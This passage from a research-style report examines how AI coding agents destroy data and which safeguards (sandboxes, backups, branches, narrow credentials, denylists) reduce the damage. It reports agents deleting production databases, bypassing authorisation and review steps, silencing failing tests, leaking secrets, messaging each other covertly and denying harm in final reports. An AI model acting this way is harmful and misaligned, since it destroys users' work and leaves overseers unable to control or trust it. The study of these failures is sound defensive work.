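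This weakens the case for the sandbox, because these are the tools that deploy software and change databases. An agent that corrects orders needs an exception for its most dangerous command, while one that only edits and tests code may rarely need any. A narrow exception can also permit more than it appears to, because an agent allowed to run a script in the project folder outside the sandbox can edit the script first. Anthropic recommends prompting a person to review each run before it starts, which brings back the problem of tired reviewers.

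Teams can avoid some exceptions by running the needed resource inside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't reach a database already running on the developer's machine, but it can reach a server it started itself. The shop could write a script that starts a temporary PostgreSQL server in the sandbox, loads sample orders, runs the tests and shuts the server down. This works for testing but not for repairing a real customer's order.

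Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its file-editing tools. Neither its sandbox nor Codex's covers the extra tool programs that users install. Anthropic at first ran such programs inside Cowork's virtual machine but later moved them out, partly because some had to work with databases on the user's computer. A developer can put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

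None of this protects a remote database that the agent has good reason to use, like the one in the shop's cleanup. A default sandbox might have done little to prevent the PocketOS deletion. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user lists the ones to hide, so an agent inside it could have found the same token. Blocking Railway's address would have stopped the deletion, but the agent was working on a staging system hosted there and probably needed that address.

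## The case for making every change reversible

A written rule did not prevent the PocketOS deletion, and a default sandbox might not have either. The company still got its data back, because Railway held copies that the agent could not reach. Kaya and colleagues make the same point about the Replit deletion and a later one at DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. Supporters of reversibility conclude that some mistakes will get past every check, so a company should make sure it can undo them.

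Undoing a mistake only requires somebody to notice it afterwards, when the damage is often obvious, whereas stopping it at a gate requires a person or program to recognise it in advance. Being able to undo changes also helps when a task needs a dangerous permission. The shop's `migrator` role can't add a column without also having the right to drop the table, but with a good backup, the shop can restore a table dropped by mistake.

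### Copies the agent cannot delete

A backup is useful only if it survives the mistake it is meant to undo. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tests, a copy of the orders table was stored beside the original, and agents asked to free disk space sometimes dropped the copy because it was the easiest space to reclaim. The original survived, but it was then the only copy, and another mistake might have destroyed it.

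Deleting or overwriting backups should therefore require a login that the agent cannot use. The shop's server could send its backups to a storage account where the server's login can add files but not delete or overwrite them. If the login that can do so is never on the developer's machine, the agent cannot destroy the backups with the credentials it finds there.

For point-in-time recovery, the server also sends its log of changes. To undo a mistake made at 10:41, an administrator loads the last backup onto a second machine and replays the log up to 10:40:59. In PostgreSQL, this also restores the server's accounts. In MySQL and MariaDB, Kaya and colleagues restored only the application's databases, and an administrator account that one scripted mistake had created was still there.

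### How many orders a restore loses

A restore cannot return anything written after the last restorable point. If a shop takes four orders an hour around the clock and an agent drops the orders table, the shop loses four orders for every hour between that point and the drop.

| Backups | Orders lost on average | Orders lost at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 2 | 4 |
| Every day | 48 | 96 |
| One copy, 90 days old | 8,640 | 8,640 |

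The average loss is half the interval's orders because the drop is equally likely to come at any time between two backups. PocketOS was in roughly the position shown in the last row until Railway recovered its data. With point-in-time recovery, the shop would lose almost nothing, since the log runs up to the moment of the drop. If the agent deleted the server's disk instead, the shop would lose any part of the log that the server had not yet sent elsewhere.

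The "clean up staging" DELETE would do less lasting damage than the table suggests. It removed only orders from before November, and the 02:00 backup contains all of them. The shop could load that backup on a second machine and copy the old orders back, losing only changes made to them since 02:00, such as a refund.

Mistakes are harder to undo when they are discovered late. Suppose an agent marks every order as shipped at 10:41 and nobody notices until 14:41. Sixteen new orders have arrived by then, and restoring the whole database to 10:41 removes them. Someone can copy them over from the damaged database, but each hour of delay adds more orders to copy and more chances of a conflict.

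### What each database can undo

Some databases can reverse certain mistakes without a backup. PostgreSQL can roll back an uncommitted DROP TABLE, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* lists adding or dropping an entire database among the few structural changes that it can't reverse. MySQL commits the open transaction before it runs a structural statement, which makes any earlier changes in that transaction permanent too. Consider an agent that tries some changes and then cancels them:

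```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2026-11-01';
CREATE INDEX orders_by_day ON orders (created_at);
ROLLBACK;
```

The rollback restores the orders on PostgreSQL, but on MySQL the CREATE INDEX first commits the DELETE, so the rollback can't restore them. MySQL's manual lists dozens of statements that do this, including GRANT and a second START TRANSACTION. The PostgreSQL wiki suggests that MySQL 5.5 changed this behaviour, but in the wiki's example the rollback removes only a new row and leaves the new table in place.

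Products differ more in what they can undo after the client has committed. Apache Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before a TRUNCATE or a DROP, and its documentation strongly advises leaving this setting on. ClickHouse's documentation says users can restore a dropped table with an UNDROP command within eight minutes by default, or within eight hours in the company's cloud service. Snowflake, a cloud data service, can copy a table as it stood before a particular statement ran, according to its *Understanding & using Time Travel*.

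| Product | DROP TABLE | TRUNCATE | DELETE or UPDATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Rollback before commit, then backup only | Rollback before commit, then backup only | Rollback before commit, then backup only |
| MySQL | Backup only | Backup only | Rollback before commit, then backup only |
| Cassandra | Automatic snapshot | Automatic snapshot | Backup only |
| ClickHouse | UNDROP for a limited time | Backup only | Backup only |
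| Snowflake | UNDROP for a limited time | Earlier version for a limited time | Earlier version for a limited time |

Most of these features protect against losing a whole table. Only Snowflake's also covers committed changes to rows, which are the changes an application's account usually has permission to make.

These features also take up disk space. Cassandra's snapshots don't expire by default, so somebody has to delete them. A user wrote in a request on the Apache Cassandra issue tracker that some operators turned the snapshots off instead. The project has since added an optional expiry time.

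### Delayed deletion

A hosting company can protect a whole server's data in a similar way. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, and Abdelwahab writes that it now delays deleting the backups too.

Such a window helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. ClickHouse's eight minutes might run out before the agent finishes its task.

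An agent's next step can also block the undo. TiDB Cloud Lake, a data service from PingCAP, keeps dropped tables for 24 hours by default, but PingCAP's *UNDROP TABLE* shows the restore command failing when a table with the same name already exists. An agent that drops a table and recreates it empty, as it might when repairing a failed migration, would cause this error.

Deletion delays inconvenience people who meant to delete something. In the Railway forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not redeploy a service because a deleted volume still counted towards the account's limit. The customer was told that customers cannot force the deletion early. But if a customer's token could force a deletion, an agent that found the token could do the same.

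### Trying a change on a branch

An agent can also make its changes on a copy first. *BranchBench* (2026), a test suite for databases, defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. Because the system stores only the differences, creating a branch can be quick even when the database is large. The shop's agent could run its cleanup on a branch of production, where the order count would fall from 51,305 to 3,095. The developer would see the drop and discard the branch, leaving the orders in production unchanged.

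Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. This shows that branches suit agents' trial-and-error work, but it doesn't show that branches reduce accidents.

Merging a good branch back is harder when customers are still placing orders. BranchBench leaves this problem out by assuming nobody else is using the database. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database for agents with a rebase operation, which moves a branch's starting point up to the latest main version. If a customer and the agent have both changed the same order, someone still has to decide which change to keep.

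The agent's program needs to branch along with the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that explores new table structures from a running Python program. If only the database branches, the program keeps outdated information about the tables, and if only the program branches, its experimental changes reach the shared database. The agent also needs a credential that opens only the branch. Otherwise, a forgotten line in a settings file could connect it to production again.

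Staging changes for review works on the same principle. Railway's website collects changes to a project, shows the differences, and applies nothing until the user deploys them. The agent at PocketOS bypassed this review step by sending its request directly to the API.

### Undo for whole tasks

Most research on agents does not cover how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works. A few groups have built systems that treat an agent's whole task like a database transaction.

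*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy and holds its messages and outside requests in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks everything together, then applies or discards it all. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but produced more deletions than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded them before any real file changed.

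Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows, some involving attacks and others ordinary mistakes. Without protection, all 45 caused harm. Cordon stopped all 45, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. Its advantage over them would probably be smaller in everyday work, because the researchers designed the workflows around risks that only become visible across several steps, which is what Cordon checks for. Cordon cannot undo changes made through tools it doesn't support, so it either blocks those changes or records that they happened.

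*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can reverse them. For a holiday booking, Atomix reserves the flight and hotel immediately but holds back the confirmation email. If a later step fails, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The researchers tested Atomix on customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a crash or a timeout. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, while most alternatives managed at most 7%. Restoring a saved state of the task (a checkpoint) and replaying from there did about as well, with 16 of 30. Atomix's advantage is in handling irreversible actions. In a separate test, it held back all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 valid ones. These tests assume that every tool is labelled correctly, and they concern tasks that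 visibly fail. If an agent writes to the wrong customer, Atomix sends the email unless an added check blocks it.

Changes inside a sandbox can now be undone in milliseconds. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, and restores the files and the running program's memory together. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for the model. Restoring takes about 2 milliseconds. Two existing sandbox systems took between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds for each operation. DeltaBox is fast enough that a harness could save a checkpoint after every command.

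A restored agent may repeat its mistake if the restore also erases its memory of it. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps a record of the failed attempt.

### What a restore cannot bring back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever restores it must already have the right to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime.

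Restoring a database does not undo effects outside it. Suppose an agent wrongly marks every order in a shop's database as shipped, and the shop's software emails thousands of customers to tell them so. Restoring the order table corrects the records but does not recall the emails, so the shop can only send an apology. The shop can return a mistaken payment but may not recover the bank's fee. If an agent publishes customers' addresses, nobody can undo the disclosure to people who have already read them.

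*ACRFence* (2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint from before a payment resets the agent's state but doesn't return the money, so the resumed agent may pay again. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Silent data errors often fail the first condition. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and, 45 days ago, an agent converted some prices twice, every remaining backup contains the wrong prices. Longer retention helps, but restoring the database from before the error would discard 45 days of good orders, so the shop would have to extract the old prices from the backup and use them to correct the wrong ones one by one.

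Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undoing an agent's mistake also destroys good work done after it. In all eight tests where another edit followed the agent's, restoring the saved file erased the later edit. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit when the two were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line. In a similar test with Git, a command to undo the last commit removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and kept the agent's. These tests were small and scripted, but they show that an undo can destroy work that the original mistake didn't affect.

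A restore also takes time. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover PocketOS's data. Crane wrote that all the company's customers were doing emergency work by hand because of the deletion.

For these reasons, Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting agents act alone only when an action has no effect or can be fully undone. Someone has to decide which actions qualify, and opinions differ. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and in 67 of the other 73, the action was rated harder to undo than before. A company can settle some of these disagreements by making the change on a test system and trying to reverse it.

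## Does the model or its surroundings decide whether harm follows?

People who want better models or clearer instructions think an agent's mistakes come mainly from its choices. Those who prefer narrow credentials, sandboxes or backups expect every model to choose badly sometimes, so they work on its surroundings: the files and logins it finds, the wording of its task, and the harness that runs it. The shop could reasonably wait for a better model if the model decides most outcomes. But waiting wouldn't help if the surroundings do, because a new model would read the same settings file and delete the same orders.

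### Causes named in 547 GitHub issues

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for the causes of safety failures in GitHub issues reported by users of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed the issues down to 789, and people read those to confirm the 547 safety failures. The researchers labelled each failure by type, task, severity and cause, using more than one label where needed.

The most common type of incident was an agent breaking an explicit instruction (221 incidents), followed by destructive operations (134) and authorisation bypasses (100), in which an agent got around an access limit or ran a command without the user's approval. Of the 326 serious incidents, the researchers rated 176 high and 150 critical, the grade for immediate and irreversible harm. In one critical incident, which destroyed no data, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte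 dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for more than 65% of the incidents. About two-thirds of the incidents in each were of high or critical severity, while over half of those in documentation and optimisation were medium or lower. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with the agent's power to change things. But bug fixing may account for so many incidents partly because people often ask agents to do it.

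| Named cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | Dropped a user's constraint while pursuing the main task | 244 |
| Security criticality blindness | Treated a sensitive file like any other | 141 |
| Agentic hallucination | Acted on a false belief about the system | 136 |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | Set up a tool without checking where it would run | 134 |
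| Reward exploitation | Got rid of an error or failing test without fixing the fault | 122 |
| Contextual retrieval failure | Lost track of the system's current state | 105 |

Most of these causes concern the model, but the study's method favoured that result. The researchers excluded six agent frameworks because their issues were mostly about tools and usage rather than failures of the underlying model. They also had to infer causes from users' complaints, which rarely include a full log and sometimes quote the agent's own explanation. In 15 incidents, they tried to distinguish failures of the model from failures of the software around it. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, but call this result preliminary.

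One incident can also support both views. A user asked an agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine, took secrets from a settings file and sent them out in a request. Al Hasan and Biswas blame the agent for not recognising that the file was sensitive. Someone who favours narrow credentials would ask why the agent could read it. A collection of complaints can't settle the question, because a researcher would need to change either the model or its surroundings while keeping the other fixed.

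### A deletion without an agent

Reports can even be wrong about whether an agent was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The programme director of TV4, the channel due to show the series, blamed a "human factor" and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

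TV4 ran the investigation itself, but its finding is better evidence than an unnamed source's account. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the series, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. A working backup would have prevented the delay no matter who or what deleted the files.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) include this story among 253 incident reports from January 2025 to October 2026. They used AI agents to compare each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account of what went wrong. Two reports, including the Swedish one, conflicted with their sources. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Completely false stories therefore seem rare, but nearly a third of the reports had some detail wrong.

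An agent's own account is even less reliable. When Wang and colleagues later ran agents on reconstructed incidents, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

### 72 incidents in real use

Of the 253 incidents, 199 were suitable for rebuilding because a source had confirmed them, an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and reproducing them did not require training a model. Most were demonstrations by researchers, vendors' own tests or reports of attack campaigns. Only 72 had caused harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Planted instructions appeared in 76 of the researchers' 89 demonstrations but in only two of the 72 real cases.

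The agent acted on the wrong target in 23 of the 72 cases. Wang and colleagues attribute another 21 to "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent did roughly what the user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. The agent disregarded an explicit instruction in only seven cases, or about 10%, compared with 40% of the GitHub incidents.

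Part of this gap comes from the labelling, because Al Hasan and Biswas could give one incident several labels, while Wang and colleagues chose the single cause closest to the agent's decision. News outlets probably also cover different failures from the ones users complain about on GitHub. The labels are uncertain too. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels and assigned the same cause to 55.

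### Removing only the hazard

Wang and colleagues then tested the explanations experimentally. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline in two versions. The incident version contains the hazard blamed in the report, and the matched control lacks only that hazard. They made 108 replications, covering 96 incidents.

In the replication of the Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a broken search in a demonstration app during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, and everything else is the same. After each session, a program inspects the database to decide whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard on a given model is a simple difference:

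```
effect = P(harm | hazard present) - P(harm | hazard removed)
```

GPT-5.6 Luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the estimated effect is 17.7 percentage points. Five models ran each version of each replication, usually three times: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. This table gives the share of incident sessions that ended in harm:

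| Replications | Number | Luna | Sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 18% | 25% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| No attacker | 48 | 20% | 24% | 26% | 31% | 29% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 21% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 32% | 43% | 29% | 44% | 43% |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

In the controls, no model caused harm in more than 1% of sessions overall. This mostly confirms that the researchers built the controls correctly, because the design required that a deliberately reckless agent cause the harm in the incident version and never in the control. The low rate shows that the harm needs the hazard, but it doesn't separate careful models from careless ones, since a model that always noticed the hazard would also have a rate near zero. The 18% to 33% rate in the incident versions is more useful because it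 shows how often current models fail to avoid a hazard that has already led another agent to cause harm.

How much the model matters seems to depend on the kind of failure. Wrong-target harm was almost equally common with all five models. In the incidents about disregarded instructions, the two GPT models never caused harm, while the other three did in about a quarter of sessions. These rates are rough, since each group had only eight to ten replications, but the pattern makes sense. Training can teach a model to obey a rule it has read, but the model can't know from training which database a settings file points to, so training can at best teach it to check.

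In the Replit replication, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. Luna never did so in 60 further sessions, so some of the other models must have done it most of the time.

Wang and colleagues also ran two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on this replication and nine others involving destructive actions. They turned off approval prompts and ran each incident three times. In the Replit case, both products stopped to ask permission because of the code freeze. Both repeated only one of the ten incidents, in which an agent copies empty placeholder files and then deletes the originals, and did so in all three runs.

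The nine replications that never produced the reported harm include one of the Kiro deletion at Amazon, but that doesn't show that a current model would have avoided the outage. Incident reports usually give the harmful command but little of the session that led to it, so Wang and colleagues had to guess the context. They consider this the main reason some replications didn't reproduce the harm.

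### What the 2% means

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much less than the task and the environment. In their analysis, differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 replications and none did in 51, so the models agreed on 69.

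The 2% is not a limit on what a better model could achieve. Suppose model A causes harm in three of ten tasks, model B causes harm in two of those three, and model C never causes any. The shares of variance depend on which two models a researcher compares:

| Models compared | Explained by the task | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 87% | 1% |
| A and C | 41% | 18% |

Switching from model A to model C prevents every accident, yet the choice between them explains only 18% of the variance, partly because seven of the ten tasks are harmless with either model. The figure is even lower when comparing A with B because those two models are so alike.

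The five models that Wang and colleagues compared are also fairly similar in strength, and they don't include stronger ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2. The 2% therefore means that switching between these five would change little about which incidents repeat. It doesn't show what a much more careful model would do. Even among the five, the worst model's overall harm rate was nearly double the best model's.

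The 75% may partly reflect how the researchers built each replication, since they had to fill gaps in the reports. As a check, they had GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the original replications, then ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. Total harm was similar, but the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. Some of the environment's apparent influence therefore comes from details the builder chose.

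### Older and newer models

The most direct evidence that the model matters comes from the incidents that the five current models did not repeat. Wang and colleagues tested older or weaker models on these incidents, including GPT-4.1-mini and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. In 23 replications, one of these models caused the reported harm with nothing else changed. In one original incident, an agent sent away cryptocurrency worth $441,000 after confusing two units. Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake, while Luna avoided it in all 60 repeated sessions.

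These 23 cases also affect how to read the study's main result, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications. The five current models produced the harm in 57 of them. Another 16 replications produced harm only after the researchers changed them, for example by allowing more steps or adding a missing product detail, and 12 never did.

Current models might have avoided some incidents because they had read about them in training. This probably had little effect, since three models that saw the opening of each replication could identify the incident in only 12 of the 108.

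Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later version of one of the five models, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five on the same set. In five of these replications, it avoided harm that at least four of the earlier models had caused. The improvement over the best of the five could be chance, because the 95% interval for Sonnet 5.5 runs from 9% to 18%. The comparison leaves out 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Sonnet 5.5 also built the replications, which may have made their hazards easier for it to spot.

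### Warnings before the harmful step

If agents cause harm because they don't recognise a hazard, telling them about it should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on the replications where each model had caused harm most often. There were 7 to 11 of these per model, and most had no attacker. They changed one thing at a time and reran the sessions. The ranges below give the lowest and highest harm rates among the models.

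| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of equal length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The notes followed every tool output. In the Replit case, the most effective one stated that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with such notes. Changing the surroundings prevented much of the harm, but the model mattered too. The notes supplied a fact the model could have looked for itself, and some models used that fact far better than others.

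The warnings are also hard to supply, because someone has to know about the hazard first. A developer who knows that the tests drop the production database would do better to point the tests at a different database than to write a warning.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already received a tool output that revealed the hazard. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions, although in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. The researchers selected sessions that ended in harm, so the sample excludes any in which an agent noticed the hazard and stopped.

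In another experiment, the researchers went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions. They had the same model choose its action at that point five times with the context unchanged, and five times after each of several small edits. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. In 53 sessions, a warning at least halved the harm wherever it appeared, which suggests that the agent had not seen the hazard. A session could count in both groups.

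In 42 sessions, the agent kept choosing the harmful step even when a warning came directly before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of these sessions, and Luna for none. Better information would therefore have helped some models much more than others.

A small change in the surroundings also mattered in a replication of an incident from July 2026. OpenAI's test agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages, and some then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, using Claude Haiku 4.5. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 agents that could not finish their task posted on it, but none did when the same line listed a read-only copy. In a run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 still posted, though those agents also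 saw a sentence about scoring that may have encouraged them.

### Defences around the model

About half of the replications also ran with defences taken from the original report or from the vendor's fix. The table shows how many of these sessions still ended in harm:

| Defence | Luna | Sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 0 of 39 | 3 of 42 | 2 of 39 | 11 of 39 | 10 of 39 |
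| Limits on tools, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 3 of 144 | 6 of 154 | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 5 of 144 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

Depending on the model, harm occurred in 2% to 5% of sessions with limits on tools and in 0% to 28% with instructions. This is good evidence for controls outside the model, because a company that relies on them is less exposed if it picks an error-prone model or its vendor releases a worse version.

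But the low rates partly reflect hindsight, because the defences were chosen after it was known what had gone wrong. A company has to choose its defences before the accident. Wang and colleagues tried variants in which the same harmful action took a different form, such as data placed at a path that a blocklist did not cover. The harm rate under the tool limits then rose to between 10% and 43%. Many of these variants imitate an attacker looking for a gap, so the increase may be smaller for ordinary mistakes.

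The perfect score for confirmation depends on the reviewer, a simulated user that never got tired and approved only actions the task had asked for. Most of Anthropic's professional testers, by contrast, approved a clearly dangerous command.

It is unclear whether confirmation also stops agents from finishing their work. Luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. Wang and colleagues think the agent may have waited at the confirmation step, or the simulated user may have refused something the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rising from 66% to 78%. The sessions with and without confirmation come from different mixes of replications, so these differences can't be attributed to confirmation alone.

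### SABER and the choice of harness

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between models. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated project folders. In 186 tasks there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do. In another 241, the project contains a warning, for example in a comment or a README file, that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe. The remaining 289 contain planted instructions. The harm rates below exclude runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused it needlessly.

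| Model | Harm when a risky shortcut was available | Harm when the project contained a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.8% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.9% | 91.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 68.3% | 82.5% |

Across all 716 tasks, harm rates range from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These are much higher than in ROGUE-AI, partly because Hu and colleagues count more things as harm. A run counts even if the agent only recommends an unsafe action, and a model judge can add violations to those that fixed rules detect but cannot remove any. Hu and colleagues also designed every task around a trap. The differences between models are therefore more useful than the rates.

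A model's ability alone doesn't explain those differences. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed more tasks than the older DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher harm rate, 79.6% compared with 72.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent has more opportunities to do damage.

SABER and ROGUE-AI presented warnings differently, which may explain why agents did poorly on SABER's tasks with warnings while warnings helped in ROGUE-AI. SABER's agents had to find the warning in the project and work out what it meant for the task, whereas in ROGUE-AI the warning appeared after every tool output and stated the consequence. This suggests that teams shouldn't rely on a line in a README to protect their databases.

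Harnesses, the programs that run the agent loop, are also part of a model's surroundings, and the evidence on them conflicts. Hu and colleagues ran all 13 models on 100 of the tasks in three harnesses. The average harm rate barely changed, at 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%, and the models kept nearly the same order. The harness mainly affected how often agents failed at the task or refused needlessly, which rose from 11% in one harness to 21% and 22% in the others. Because the experiment compared harnesses, it provides little evidence about permission checks or sandboxes.

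*HarnessRisk* (2026), which tests attacks, found that changing the harness could make the same model more than four times as likely to cause harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which also tests attacks, found that the choice of harness mattered more for stronger models, while weaker ones often caused harm in every harness. If this pattern also holds for ordinary mistakes, the harness will matter more as models improve.

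## Which controls reduce losses from database commands?

In the replications of past incidents, limits on tools reduced harm to a few percent of sessions, but the researchers chose those limits knowing what had gone wrong. Kaya and colleagues instead took most of their controls from database vendors' documentation and applied the same controls to every mistake. They also preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before the main experiment, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

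In one part of the study, scripts make the mistakes and no model is involved. In the other, live agents work on tasks that contain a hazard.

### Four set-ups and a measure of loss

Both parts use an invented shop with production and staging data. Every 50th production row is marked as one the shop must keep for legal reasons. The main outcome is whether marked rows are still missing or altered beyond what the task required after someone has tried the database's own recovery features. A program compares the data before and after, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

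| Set-up | What it consists of | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The login from the vendor's quickstart guide, usually an administrator's | Scripts and agents |
| Least privilege | A login that can read and change rows but, on most products, can't drop or empty a whole table | Scripts and agents |
| Denylist | The default login behind a filter that refuses certain statement patterns | Scripts |
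| Minimum backup | A backup made with the vendor's tools, plus the log of changes where there is one | Scripts |

The main outcome misses some damage because only one row in 50 is marked. In one task, five orders with negative totals were breaking a nightly report, and the user asked the agent to get the report working. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted production orders but no marked ones, so the main outcome excludes those trials.

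### 22 scripted mistakes

The scripts tested 22 mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, skipping any mistake that could not occur on a given product. With the default login and no backup, 68 combinations of mistake and product permanently destroyed marked rows. In this setup, only one mistake, a DROP inside a transaction that the script then rolled back, had different outcomes on different products.

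SQLite has no user accounts, so the comparison of access controls covers the 53 losses on the other three products:

| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the stronger denylist | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
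| Dropping a table with an administrator login found elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Using a form the denylist is known to miss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction, then rolling back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 | 41 |

A simpler denylist that matched only keywords stopped 29. The minimum backup restored the marked rows in all 53 cases and in all 15 SQLite cases.

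The totals depend on how many mistakes of each kind the researchers wrote, so they don't show what share of everyday accidents each control would stop. The stronger denylist did better than least privilege largely because of the six mass updates, and that result is close to circular. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote its rule against updates with no condition in the same week as the mistakes, which included such updates. Least privilege has a similar advantage on structural changes, because the researchers defined it as a login that can't make any. No difference between the two controls in any row of the table was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

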